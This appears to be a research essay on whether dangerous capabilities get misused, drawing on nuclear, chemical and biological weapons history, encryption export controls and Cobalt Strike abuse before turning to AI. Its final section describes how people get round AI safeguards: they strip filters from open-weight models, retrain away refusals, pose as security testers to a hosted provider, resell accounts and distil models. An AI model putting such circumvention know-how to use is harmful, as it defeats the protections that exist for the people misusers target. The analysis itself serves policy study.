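People do not act independently, since a war, a fashion or a newly published method can influence many of them at once. If the 10,000 actors have no interest in misuse nine years out of ten, but each has a 1% chance of misusing the technology in the tenth, each actor's average chance is still 0.1% a year. The chance of at least one misuse in a given year falls from near certainty to 10%, but the long-run number of misuses stays the same because the bad year brings about 100 of them. Imitation makes the bunching worse, and Bostrom expects that after a first attack the idea would be on everybody's mind.

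Intentions also differ from person to person, but this does not make misuse less likely if the average stays the same. If 9,990 of the 10,000 would never misuse the capability and ten certainly would, the average is again 0.1%, and misuse is certain every year. The risk does depend on how people come to be among the 10,000. A capability given only to vetted hospital laboratories will reach fewer would-be poisoners than the average suggests, while one sold on a criminal forum will reach many more.

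The assumption that everyone succeeds is the most generous one. If each actor has a 0.1% chance of trying in a given year, and only one try in 100 works, the chance of at least one successful misuse among 10,000 actors drops to 9.5% a year. Many people who would like to do something terrible are not good at it. But this is least reassuring about determined experts, the main concern here, whose attempts by definition have a fair chance of working.

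That leaves deterrence, which is where history has the most to say.

### Why states have held back

The world has gone more than 80 years without a nuclear attack. *The Nuclear Taboo* (Tannenwald, 1999) lists cases that fear of retaliation, the obvious explanation, cannot account for. For about ten years after 1945, the United States had either the only nuclear weapons in the world or an overwhelming lead, yet it did not use them in Korea. Nor did it use them later in Vietnam or against Iraq in 1991. Britain did not use them in the Falklands, and the Soviet Union accepted defeat in Afghanistan without using them. None of these opponents could have retaliated with nuclear weapons of its own.

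The opponents do not seem to have been very frightened either. China attacked American forces in Korea, and Argentina seized islands from a nuclear power. Tannenwald suggests that they may have counted on a widespread belief that using nuclear weapons is wrong.

Tannenwald calls this belief a taboo. It is distinct from the fact that nobody has used the weapons, which could have other causes, including luck. The taboo partly prohibits using them first, but it also shapes how governments see themselves, because abstaining has become part of what it means to be a "civilised" state. Tannenwald argues that any explanation of non-use must include the taboo, though not that it is the whole explanation or even most of it.

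The restraint has extended to building nuclear weapons, and many countries that could have built them chose not to. Sweden, Switzerland and Australia once assumed that they would acquire them as the next step in modernizing their arms, but none of them did. American protection cannot explain all of these decisions, since Sweden and Switzerland had no American guarantee.

Two details weaken the case for optimism. Tannenwald counts a nuclear weapon as used only when somebody drops or launches it outside a test, but acknowledges that governments rely on nuclear weapons all the time to threaten and deter. If that counts as use, they have been in use since 1945. The taboo may also have made other weapons look acceptable by comparison. In Vietnam, the United States dropped conventional bombs with the combined explosive force of dozens of Hiroshima bombs.

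Researchers also disagree about how strong the taboo is. *Nuclear Shibboleths* (Goddard and Larkin, 2025) reviews survey experiments that asked the public about imaginary attacks. In one, on a nuclear strike against al-Qaeda, Americans cared much more about whether the weapon would work than about any moral prohibition. Later surveys found similar attitudes in Britain, France and Israel, although support fell as expected civilian deaths rose. Other researchers repeated the al-Qaeda experiment with added questions about ethics and law, and found that norms against targeting civilians did restrain people. Surveys are a weak test of the taboo, because the people answering them do not have to order a strike.

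Predictions about future nuclear use depend on which explanation is correct. Goddard and Larkin consider accurate, low-yield nuclear weapons, which their supporters say could destroy a target while killing few civilians. Such weapons could make nuclear use more likely if governments have held back because of the scale of destruction, but should make little difference if governments regard any use of nuclear weapons as unacceptable. The restraint of the past 80 years might therefore depend on features of the technology that engineers are changing.

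Chemical weapons are a harsher test because they are cheaper and many more countries can make them. In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo*, the political scientist Richard Price argued that neither their cruelty nor their military shortcomings fully explain why governments came to reject them, since armies kept other weapons that were just as cruel. He traced the norm to political history, including an 1899 international declaration against poison gas shells, made before any army had used them in a major war. The norm failed completely in the First World War. In the Second, the main armies in Europe held large stocks of gas but did not use it against each other on the battlefield.

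Governments have repeatedly broken the norm against using chemical weapons. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, Japan used it in China, Iraq used it against Iran and its own Kurdish population in the 1980s, and the Syrian government used it in the civil war that began in 2011. Most of the victims could not retaliate in kind, which suggests that fear of retaliation explains much of the restraint that people credit to the norm. Aum Shinrikyo, a non-state group with no territory to lose, released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995 and killed more than a dozen people.

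### What a clean record can prove

Someone who believes in the many-actors argument can reply that the restraint of nuclear states is weak evidence of how thousands of anonymous people would behave. Only nine states have nuclear weapons. Each has a capital city, a population and a reputation to lose, which the anonymous people do not, and everyone would probably know who had launched an attack. Bostrom makes the related point that it is not very alarming for a handful of actors to be able to launch a nuclear strike if only one in a million of those with the ability would choose to.

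The reply is stronger than it first appears, because the nuclear record would probably look much the same if the 0.1% figure were right. There have been about 500 "state-years" without a nuclear attack, counting each of the nine states from roughly the year it acquired the bomb. If each state had a 1% chance of attacking every year, the chance of a record this clean would be less than 1%. At 0.1%, it would be about 61%. The years since 1945 are therefore good evidence that the risk per state is below 1% a year, but almost no evidence that it is below 0.1%, which was enough to make misuse practically certain among 10,000 actors.

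The calculation treats all states and years as alike, although they differ. A more careful one would give somewhat different numbers, but it would still cover only nine states. A better way to learn what large numbers of hard-to-identify people do with a harmful capability is to study a field that has many such people.

### Attacks that do not pay

Computer crime is such a field. Criminals can reach billions of people over the internet, often from a country whose police will not pursue them. Many of those people use weak passwords and ignore security advice. If criminals took every opportunity, nearly everyone would be a victim all the time. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* observes that only a small fraction of users seem to be victims in any given year, and looks for the reason in the economics of the attacks.

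An attack that takes effort for each target, unlike a fraudulent mass email, can be unprofitable even when many of the targets are defenceless. Suppose some people use a pet's name as their bank password, and that it costs a thief 50 cents per person to find the name and try it. The trick works on one person in 200, the bank blocks half of the resulting thefts, and each successful theft brings in $100. The thief then takes in an average of 25 cents for every 50 cents spent. Trying it on a million people would get the thief into 5,000 accounts, at a net loss of $250,000.

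The 5,000 people with bad passwords are safe because the thief cannot tell in advance who they are and would waste effort on the 995,000 others, not because of their own precautions. Competition protects them further, since several thieves may go after the same accounts and have to share the proceeds.

This protection depends entirely on the cost of trying each person. If that cost fell from 50 cents to 10, the same scheme would make $150,000, and the same people would become victims without having changed anything. An opportunity for misuse is therefore not necessarily safe just because everyone has ignored it for years. Automation is the most obvious way for the cost to fall.

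The economics explains why most people escape most attacks, but it doesn't protect people who are worth singling out. According to *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker*, someone who puts effort into each victim needs victims who are worth much more than average and can be identified. A company with a large bank balance and a public address meets both conditions. An attacker who wants revenge or is spying for a government may not care about money at all, so the economics offers little reassurance to a target such as a defence ministry.

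### What happens to known software flaws

Software flaws provide the closest thing to a direct count of how many harmful opportunities people take. When researchers find a flaw that could let an intruder into a program, they usually publish it in a catalogue that anyone can read. The security company VulnCheck keeps a list of the flaws that attackers are known to have used. *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the company added 495 flaws to this list in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the flaws published in those months.

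The 1.4% is weaker evidence than it first appears against the idea that people will misuse whatever they can. Nearly 99 in 100 public flaws seem to go unused even though there are plenty of criminals, but the figure compares the number of flaws added to the list with the number published. It doesn't measure what share of published flaws attackers eventually use. The 495 include older flaws that attackers began using only recently, and many of the flaws published in 2026 may yet be used. Half of those added to the list had been public for more than 80 days, and Garrity warns that use can come months or years after publication. The list also leaves out attacks that nobody noticed, and skilled intelligence services try hard to avoid detection.

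The ratio is also falling, from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023, because people are finding flaws faster than attackers are using them. Newly exploited flaws rose by 10% compared with the previous six months, while newly published ones rose by 45%. The faster discovery is partly due to AI. Garrity identified 1,061 flaws found with AI assistance, and attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, which is close to the overall figure.

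Google's count also shows that exploited flaws are a small share of those disclosed but are growing in number. Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*, reports that Google's researchers counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August 2026, already more than the 127 they counted in all of 2025. Over those eight months, monthly disclosures rose from about 5,000 to more than 10,000. Google's totals are well below VulnCheck's, presumably because the two have different inclusion rules, so the trend is more informative than the totals.

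For a defender, the percentage of flaws that get used can be misleading, because an attacker needs only one way in. In a separate report, VulnCheck (2026) found that attackers used barely 1% of the flaws disclosed in 2025, but that many different kinds of attackers used them, did so quickly, and often caused disproportionate damage. Attackers leave most flaws alone because they can pick the ones that suit them. Most of the other 99% were perhaps too awkward to use, affected programs that few people run, or gave access to nothing worth having.

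The evidence from computer crime contradicts the claim that people will misuse at scale whatever they can. But it supports the claim that in a large, anonymous population, somebody will take the good opportunities for misuse every week.

### What is left of the principle

"Any capability that exists will be used" is false as it stands. Countries that could have built nuclear weapons declined to, the nine that have them have not used one in war since 1945, and attackers have so far ignored most of the software flaws they could read about. A more accurate version makes the amount of misuse depend on a product:

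misuses per year = number of capable actors × chance that each one tries × chance that a try succeeds

The number on the left is an average, and it can be far below one. Fear of punishment, moral norms and poor returns all make people less likely to try. None of them reduces that chance to zero for everyone, so when a capability becomes cheap, easy and widespread, and its users are hard to identify, somebody will eventually do harm with it. Widespread misuse requires a further incentive, usually profit. Bostrom's remedy for the most dangerous cases is to greatly expand preventive policing to stop the few people whom ordinary incentives do not deter.

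The argument from the range of motives is about rare, disturbed people in a huge crowd, which does not describe most determined experts. A criminal group steals because stealing is its business, and an intelligence service breaks into foreign computers because its government tells it to. There may be only a few dozen such organisations with a given capability, but each is almost certain to try using it whenever it serves their purpose, and their chance of success is high. A capability useful for fraud or espionage can therefore be misused even if it never reaches thousands of people. For a weapon that would kill indiscriminately, most of the same organisations have strong reasons to hold back, so the danger depends much more on how many others can get it.

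## What happened when older dual-use technologies were withheld?

How many people can get a technology depends on what they need to make or copy it, which may be a rare material, a skill that takes years to learn, or just a file. Governments and companies have tried to withhold nuclear weapons, chemical and biological weapons, strong encryption and a popular hacking tool. All of these technologies still reached people whom those governments and companies wanted to exclude, but what those people needed ranged from an internet connection to hundreds of millions of dollars.

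### Nuclear weapons

By the spring of 1964, four countries had tested nuclear weapons. President Kennedy had warned a year earlier that there could be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. The Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, which designed weapons for the American government, set out to learn how far a newcomer could get without access to secrets. It asked two young physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a bomb using only published material.

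The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified documents, has collected the surviving records of this "Nth Country Experiment". The physicists could use Livermore's computers, but they could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, so that its members' reactions wouldn't give them hints. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. Livermore had expected the project to take one year, but it took three. Afterwards James Frank, a veteran weapons designer, told them that their bomb would have been about as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

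In *Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment* (2012), the historian Alex Wellerstein describes the stir that the experiment's report caused when it became public. The official study found that bomb design had essentially no secrets left, which raised the question of what would stop a terrorist from designing a bomb if three young physicists could.

The main obstacle to building a nuclear bomb is the material. Dobson and Selden only had to design a bomb, which took three person-years, but an appendix to their report estimated what it would cost a country to build some. Producing the plutonium would be the major expense. The plants would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run (roughly $600 million and $100 million in today's money), and would need several hundred staff.

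Enriched uranium and plutonium are the classic example of dual-use materials that can be restricted. Making either takes a large industrial plant, which few organisations own, and material used in one bomb cannot be used in another. Inspectors can measure what enters and leaves a plant and ask about any difference, but they can do nothing similar with a published design. The National Security Archive still considers access to the material the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons, although it thinks design information deserves protection too.

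The participants also had an easier task than they would have had in real life. When officials asked whether any three physicists could have succeeded, Frank suggested not, because these three ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They knew that a bomb was possible, which the wartime scientists at Los Alamos had not known when they started. Nobody built their bomb, so the experiment didn't test whether a new country's workshops could have made the parts properly.

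A. Q. Khan's customers had serious trouble making parts properly. In the 1970s Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, stole plans for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, from the European company Urenco. He used the plans in Pakistan's weapons programme and later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. Montgomery argues in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that Khan's network slowed its customers down, contrary to the usual view that it sped up the spread of nuclear weapons.

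Urenco had abandoned the design before Khan stole it, and the plans were incomplete and inaccurate. They also lacked the designers' tacit knowledge, skill learned by practice that written instructions do not convey. A plan might specify a material and a tolerance without explaining why the designers chose them, so an engineer who could not get that material could not tell whether another would work. Pakistan dropped its own simpler design in favour of Khan's and, by an estimate that Montgomery cites, took six years to complete the new one. Countries that developed simple centrifuges themselves took an average of two years.

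The network also made its customers easier to catch. They were all buying parts for the same machines, so intelligence agencies knew what to look for. American and British agencies knew by 2000 that Khan was supplying Libya, and in 2003 the authorities intercepted a shipment of parts after tracking it from the factory. Knowledge of the machines later helped the saboteurs who attacked Iran's enrichment programme with the Stuxnet computer virus.

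Pakistan did get the bomb, but Montgomery concludes that the spread of centrifuges was, on balance, a success for nuclear nonproliferation. The comparison of six years with two only weakly supports this. Montgomery notes that the buyers wanted shortcuts because they doubted that they could make the equipment themselves, so on their own they might have taken far longer than two years, or never finished.

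North Korea is the hardest case for the argument, because missing skill delayed the country but did not stop it. It chose a better centrifuge design than Iran and Libya did, and was probably making the parts itself by 2009. Its first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan's centrifuges did not make it happen sooner, but Montgomery accepts that they have since added to North Korea's stockpile.

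Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared. Controls on material help explain this, but so does a lack of interest. Japan, West Germany and several other countries looked into building a bomb and went no further, while Brazil and Argentina went a little further and then stopped. Montgomery thinks weak motivation was a significant reason. The small number of nuclear states is therefore an unreliable measure of how well controls work against a government that wants a bomb.

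### Chemical and biological weapons

Biology has no equivalent of enriched uranium, because dangerous microbes occur in nature and multiply by themselves. Chemical weapons are an intermediate case, because governments can restrict the ingredients, but many of those have ordinary industrial uses.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make chemical and biological weapons in the early 1990s, with advantages that few terrorists have had. It had tens of thousands of followers, including trained scientists, and some estimates put its assets at about a billion dollars. It bought supplies through companies it owned, and the police were reluctant to investigate a registered religion.

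The cult's chemists partly succeeded. Their nerve gas attack on the Tokyo underground killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. The cult was rich and had worked for years, but it killed far fewer people than it had hoped to.

Aum Shinrikyo's biologists did worse than its chemists. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, calls the cult's biological weapons programme the most extensive by a non-state group yet discovered. The programme failed, although Bleek finds that repeated failures did not deter the cult.

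Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, led a long investigation into the cult's difficulties with chemical and biological weapons, published as *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012). It drew on extensive interviews with important members of the cult, some of them on death row, according to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes Danzig's explanation that a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe, but with bacteria "you need to have a hands-on feel".

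A bread recipe has the same limitation. An instruction to knead the dough until it is ready helps only someone who already knows what ready dough feels like, which most people learn from another cook or by trial and error. A laboratory technique can depend on dozens of such judgements, and a beginner whose experiment fails may not be able to tell which one was wrong.

Aum's failure is good evidence that biological weapons are difficult to develop, but much weaker evidence that access control works, because the cult faced so few controls. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for instance, did not take effect until 1997. Better controls would probably have added to the cult's troubles, but its biologists lacked the skill to succeed even without them.

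#### The Soviet programme

A state can overcome a lack of skill by employing enough people for long enough. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons, then ran a secret programme to develop them for nearly two decades. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military sites and nearly 50 other institutes and factories, which worked under the cover of the Academy of Sciences, the ministries of health and agriculture, and a supposedly civilian drug company. The treaty provided for no inspections, so it withheld these weapons only on paper. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, whose deaths Soviet officials blamed on bad meat.

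In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) studied the American and Soviet bioweapons programmes and found that having the necessary information and expertise did not guarantee success. People also have to work together well enough to solve problems that no document anticipates. According to ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, she argues that central planning, shortages, political interference and secrecy pushed Soviet staff to follow "correct" procedures and, in some cases, to fake results.

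An underrated benefit of a ban is that secrecy damages the programmes that violate it. A government that has to hide a programme must split it up and restrict conversation among its scientists, who would normally pass on tacit knowledge by talking freely. The ban did not prevent the Soviet programme, but it probably made it less efficient than an open programme with the same budget.

When the Soviet Union collapsed, its weapons scientists kept their skills but suddenly had little or no pay. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development* examined a former weapons plant in Kazakhstan and concluded that money, recipes and equipment were not enough to make a militarily useful weapon, because much of the necessary knowledge came from the former staff's experience. Western governments paid many of these scientists to do civilian research. In effect, they treated experienced people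 as the resource to control, although people are harder to count than kilograms of uranium and can teach others their skills.

#### The anthrax letters

If few people outside official laboratories have the skill to make a biological weapon, then the people most able to make one already have access to those laboratories.

In 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, who died in 2008 before prosecutors could bring charges. A National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from, so the FBI's conclusion rests partly on circumstantial evidence.

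If the FBI was right, the attacker spent almost nothing, because the job provided the training, equipment and bacteria. Bleek counts the letters and Aum's programme as the only two known non-state attempts of their kind. Aum was wealthy but had no experience, and it failed, while a lone insider with decades of experience apparently succeeded. Two cases cannot establish a rule, but they fit the idea that skill matters more than money. Licences and background checks are a poor defence against such an insider, who had a legitimate reason for access and had kept that access for years.

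After these attacks, as after the first nuclear tests, many people expected much worse to follow soon. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that several senior public figures and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. No terrorist attack on the scale they feared had happened by the time of the review, about 25 years after Aum was active. This is partly because there were few attempts, so this record, like the nuclear one, reflects motives as well as difficulty.

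### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. During the 1990s the United States let people use strong encryption within the country but restricted its export, arguing that terrorists, criminals and hostile governments could use it to hide their communications.

The rules distinguished strong encryption from weak largely by the key's length in bits. A key of *n* bits has 2^*n* possible values, so every extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. The usual limit for exported software was 40 bits for much of the decade, and later 56. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days. The same machine would need more than eight billion times the age of the universe to try every value of a 128-bit key. The export limit therefore determined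 whether anybody with a moderate budget could read a foreign customer's messages.

But foreign customers did not have to buy American encryption. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (1999), Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than a count made 17 months earlier. On average, they were as good as American products. Some sellers used American export rules in their advertising, warning customers about red tape and weakened security. The German company Brokat entered internet banking by offering banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers, and within four years it had half of the European market.

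Americans for Computer Privacy, a trade group that the government also consulted on its encryption policy, partly funded this research. Only about 167 of the 805 products used strong encryption, so the total somewhat overstates the problem. But a determined buyer needed only one strong product, and some encryption programs were free to download.

The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) defended the US controls by arguing that a core group of companies supplied much of the world's encryption, and that the new foreign producers were mostly in countries that shared American security concerns. That was true of Britain, Germany and Canada, which had the most products, but the list of 35 countries also included Russia and Iran. A 1996 executive order had already declared that exports could harm national security even where comparable foreign products existed. Officials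 could consider those products when deciding on a licence, but they did not have to.

The controls were also hard to enforce. The bureau acknowledged that software could be sent over the internet and that controls were harder to enforce on open-source programs, whose code anyone can read and copy. One company told the bureau that controls on internet sales were unenforceable because sellers could not verify who was buying.

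In January 2000 the government dropped most of its restrictions on encryption exports. After a technical review, companies could export encryption of any strength to any non-government customer outside the embargoed countries. They could also sell ordinary retail products to foreign governments. In October the government removed the waiting period for exports to the European Union and eight other countries. In fiscal year 2000 the bureau approved 842 licence applications worth about $1.9 billion and refused nine, worth about $3 million. Exporters presumably did not apply for sales they expected officials to refuse, so the nine refusals understate the effect of the rules, but the rules were plainly no longer holding back much trade.

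The controls probably had some effect before then. An earlier study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency, which Hoffman and colleagues summarise, found that the controls may have discouraged American companies from improving the security of general-purpose software. Most people use whatever encryption comes with their browser or email program, so the controls were more effective against people who were not trying to hide anything in particular than against criminals and foreign agencies with a reason to look for alternatives.

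Export restrictions on encryption still put ordinary users at risk long after the rules changed. In 2015 researchers discovered that many websites still accepted the deliberately weak "export-grade" encryption of the 1990s, and that an eavesdropper could trick some browsers into using it.

*A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) counted the products again when American officials were again considering limits, this time a requirement to build in access for the police. It found at least 865 products from 55 countries, 546 of them from outside the United States (Schneier, *Worldwide Encryption Products Survey*). That is fewer foreign products than in 1999, though from more countries. The drop may mean nothing, because the two surveys used different methods and the market had changed completely in between. It might also be a sign that foreign companies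 lost a selling point once American ones could export freely. Either way, a law that bound only American companies would have left hundreds of foreign alternatives.

### Cobalt Strike

Companies hire security testers to break into their networks before criminals do. Testers use a program called Cobalt Strike to imitate what an intruder does after getting in. Fortra, which owns the program, checks customers' identities before selling to them. A licence cost $3,500 a year in 2020 (SiliconANGLE, 2020), which a professional criminal group could easily afford, so the identity check was the more serious barrier.

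Fortra's vetting, however good, applied only to people who asked the company for a copy, and criminals got round it by copying the program. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) explains that they stole older versions and altered them to work without a licence. In 2020 somebody also published what appeared to be reconstructed code for the program with the licence check removed.

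Microsoft links ransomware that criminals spread with these unlicensed copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and some of the attacks delayed chemotherapy. Groups acting for Russia, China, Vietnam and Iran also used unlicensed copies, though their governments could surely have afforded to develop something similar.

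The need for tacit knowledge did little to keep criminals from using Cobalt Strike. Britain's National Crime Agency points out that the legal version came with free training guides and videos, so criminals needed little skill or money to use the program. Fortra had reasonably tried to make it easy for customers to learn. Unlike a stolen centrifuge plan, software can also carry out many of the steps that would otherwise take practice.

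#### The campaign against unlicensed copies

In March 2023 Microsoft, Fortra and an association of healthcare organisations obtained an American court order allowing them to disrupt servers running unlicensed copies of Cobalt Strike. SecurityWeek reports that their lawsuit was against 16 unidentified people, including members of three ransomware groups. In one week in June 2024, the National Crime Agency and its partners targeted 690 instances of the software in 27 countries, and 593 of them (86%) went offline.

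Fortra reports in *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* that the number of unauthorised copies it could see fell by 80% in two years. The company and its partners also seized more than 200 web domains. Takedowns became faster, with copies going offline in under a week on average in the United States and under two weeks worldwide. A criminal group can still keep the program, but it has to keep setting up new servers.

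Fortra has an interest in reporting good news, and outside figures are less impressive. The security company Bridewell also tracks the servers that attackers use. Its *2026 Cyber Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) puts Cobalt Strike at 38.4% of the hacking tools the company observed in 2025, down from 42% the year before. The share of its main rival, the free program Sliver, rose from about 15% to 23.2%.

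This looks like substitution, with criminals moving from a tool under pressure to one that nobody was policing. The underlying numbers are more ambiguous.

| Tool | Servers in 2024 (approximate) | Servers in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt Strike | 6,300 | 3,944 | −37% |
| Sliver | 2,250 | 2,381 | +6% |
| All other tools | 6,450 | 3,947 | −39% |

The 2024 figures are rough because they are Bridewell's percentages multiplied by its total of "15,000+". Even so, Sliver gained share mainly because the counts for everything else fell, which is not what one would expect if thousands of Cobalt Strike users had switched to it. The other tools declined about as much as Cobalt Strike did, even though Fortra's campaign did not target them. This suggests a general cause, possibly a change in what Bridewell could detect. However, another page of the same report gives Cobalt Strike more than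 6,000 servers in 2025, which would mean it hardly declined.

A second company, Recorded Future, found that Cobalt Strike still made up about half of the offensive security tools it detected in 2025. The company's *2025 Year in Review* attributes the program's falling share partly to the growth of competing tools and partly to the company's wider coverage of them. It warns against close comparisons between years.

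Fortra, Microsoft and the police took down many unlicensed copies of Cobalt Strike, which probably made such copies scarcer and harder to run. The campaign did not stop criminals from using the program, perhaps partly because many of the servers were in places where Western courts and police have less influence. Bridewell found 42% of Cobalt Strike servers in China and another 16% in Hong Kong. Microsoft expected criminals to try again and said from the start that one operation would not be enough.

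The licence failed to keep the program from criminals, but it made their copies plainly illegal, so Microsoft and Fortra could use copyright claims in court. Nobody can bring the same claim against a criminal who runs an unmodified copy of a free tool such as Sliver.

### How the cases compare, and where AI fits

Training a model, running one and using its output to cause physical harm have different requirements, so AI has three rows in the table.

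| Technology | Choke point | Tacit knowledge | Number of suppliers | Cost of copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Strong: enriched uranium or plutonium | High | Few, mostly states | Low for a design, hundreds of millions of dollars for the material |
| Chemical weapons | Partial: some ingredients | Moderate for trained chemists | Many chemical companies | Low for a recipe, but every batch needs ingredients and equipment |
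| Biological weapons | Weak: microbes multiply | High | Many laboratories, and nature | Low for a recipe, high for the skill |
| Encryption | None | Low for users, high for designers | Hundreds of companies by 1999 | Almost nothing |
| Hacking tools | Weak: police can seize servers, but attackers can replace them | Low to moderate | One for Cobalt Strike, several for rival tools | Almost nothing |
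| AI: training a leading model | Strong: large numbers of specialised chips | High | Few companies | Very high to repeat the training, low to copy the finished file |
| AI: running a model | Weak for open-weight models; the provider's servers for hosted ones | Low | Many | Almost nothing for an open-weight file, plus the hardware to run it |
| AI: causing physical harm | Whatever the particular weapon requires | As for that weapon | As for that weapon | As for that weapon |

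Training an AI model comes closest to the nuclear case because it takes specialised chips in quantities that are hard to hide, and engineers who have learned from earlier attempts. But whereas each bomb needs its own enriched uranium, a model only has to be trained once and can then be run in as many copies as the available computers can handle. A thief who steals the model file avoids the expensive training stage. Controls on chips can therefore limit who trains new models without limiting who uses existing ones.

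An open-weight model spreads much as encryption software did in the 1990s, when sellers could not verify who was downloading a program and a rule in one country did not bind developers in another. The main difference is that a large model needs more powerful hardware to run, which also distinguishes it from copied films. A hosted model is more like Cobalt Strike, because the company that provides it can check its customers. Unlike Cobalt Strike's customers, though, users of a hosted model never receive a copy that they could alter and pass on.

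Anyone who wants to cause physical harm with the help of an AI model still faces the barriers that limited misuse of older technologies, and the most dependable of these is scarce material. A model that could guide someone through laboratory work might replace some of the tacit knowledge that Aum Shinrikyo's biologists lacked, but it could not supply plutonium.

Montgomery expects AI to have little net effect on the spread of nuclear weapons. It might help engineers develop centrifuge parts more quickly, but it might also help inspectors find the factories that make them. Montgomery accepts that digital technologies are harder to contain, but argues that they are difficult to put to use. This argument is persuasive for enriching uranium, which requires a plant, but much less so for fraud or hacking, where the misuser needs no plant and software can perform most of the task.

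Nuclear controls have had political advantages as well. In the preface to *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* (Harris, 2016), Robert Rosner writes that governments broadly agree on restricting nuclear technology but not biology or information technology, and that many biologists oppose limits on publishing research. Investigators can also sometimes trace nuclear material to its source. Governments have publicly blamed many cyberattacks on particular intelligence services, so Rosner was too pessimistic in thinking that tracing them might be practically impossible. But governments usually assign blame long after the attack, and the people responsible can seldom be brought to trial.

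## How do professionals get capable AI, and how far do safeguards stop them?

Criminal groups and intelligence services rarely need to train their own AI model, because they can use someone else's. They can download an open-weight model, pose as an ordinary customer of a hosted one, or buy access through an account another person opened. With more money and skill, they can also copy a hosted model by asking it a great many questions, or steal the file that contains it.

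State-associated groups already use AI tools in cyber operations, according to security analyses by AI companies cited in the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). These analyses cover only the misuse that companies detect. A developer cannot detect misuse by someone running an open-weight model on their own machines, so the public record probably overstates the share of misuse that involves hosted models.

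### Downloading a model

In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some at an academy of the People's Liberation Army, had adapted an early version of Meta's open-weight Llama model into a tool for military intelligence. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the researchers already had the model's weights. Meta replied that the researchers had used a single, outdated version.

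Downloaded models usually come with some safeguards, but users can quickly remove them, as the internet security engineer Rescorla (2026) explains in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*. Filters that screen questions and answers are separate from the model, so someone who runs it can leave them out. Training can make the model itself refuse requests, but further training can reverse this with little loss of ability. Most misusers do not need to do the retraining themselves, since versions without refusals are widely available.

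Testers at Britain's AI Security Institute found open-weight models about 15 times easier to compromise than hosted ones, according to *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Davies, the head of the institute's red team. A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses. One alternative is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. In October 2026 the institute found this effective in open-weight models of proteins, but warned that further training might undo it.

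Running a model also takes hardware. Rescorla notes that the least demanding models run on an ordinary laptop, while the most capable need specialised machines. A criminal group with $1 million can presumably rent such machines, though the model it runs will be somewhat less capable than the best hosted ones.

Amateurs sometimes pay for services that advertise a special AI for hackers but run on an ordinary model under a new name. These customers may be buying something they could have downloaded, and this market is very little evidence of what professionals do.

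### Getting in through the front door

A group that wants the best model has to deal with a company that screens requests and closes accounts. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The attackers claimed to work for a security firm testing its clients' defences. They broke into a few of their targets before Anthropic closed the accounts.

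The claim was believable because security firms do use AI to run such tests. The group's activity over time exposed it, since an attack on 30 organisations produces many requests for a provider to examine. Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September and spent about ten days investigating it, banning accounts as it found them.

Other misusers never deal with the provider. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in attacks by people using AI, some with cheap open models and some with illicitly resold access to hosted ones. When access is resold, an identity check doesn't identify the real user. If the provider closes the account, the reseller has to replace it but can spread the cost across many customers. This undermines the earlier calculation about the cost of new accounts, which assumed that each misuser would bear it alone.

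Reselling has drawbacks for the buyer. The reseller can read everything that passes through the account, which a careful intelligence service would dislike, and requests from many people on one account may look odd to the provider. Neither drawback is likely to matter much to a fraud group in a hurry.

### Copying a model by questioning it

AI developers often use a technique called distillation, in which they put many questions to a large model and train a smaller one to give similar answers. A rival can do the same to a hosted model without permission. The rival never obtains the original file, but gets a model with some of the same skills that runs on the rival's own computers, where the original provider's filters don't apply.

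Rescorla describes reports from 2026 in which OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese AI companies of trying this. Both named DeepSeek, and Anthropic also named Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Anthropic said the companies disguised where their questions came from and mixed them with harmless ones. It attributed more than three million exchanges to Moonshot AI.

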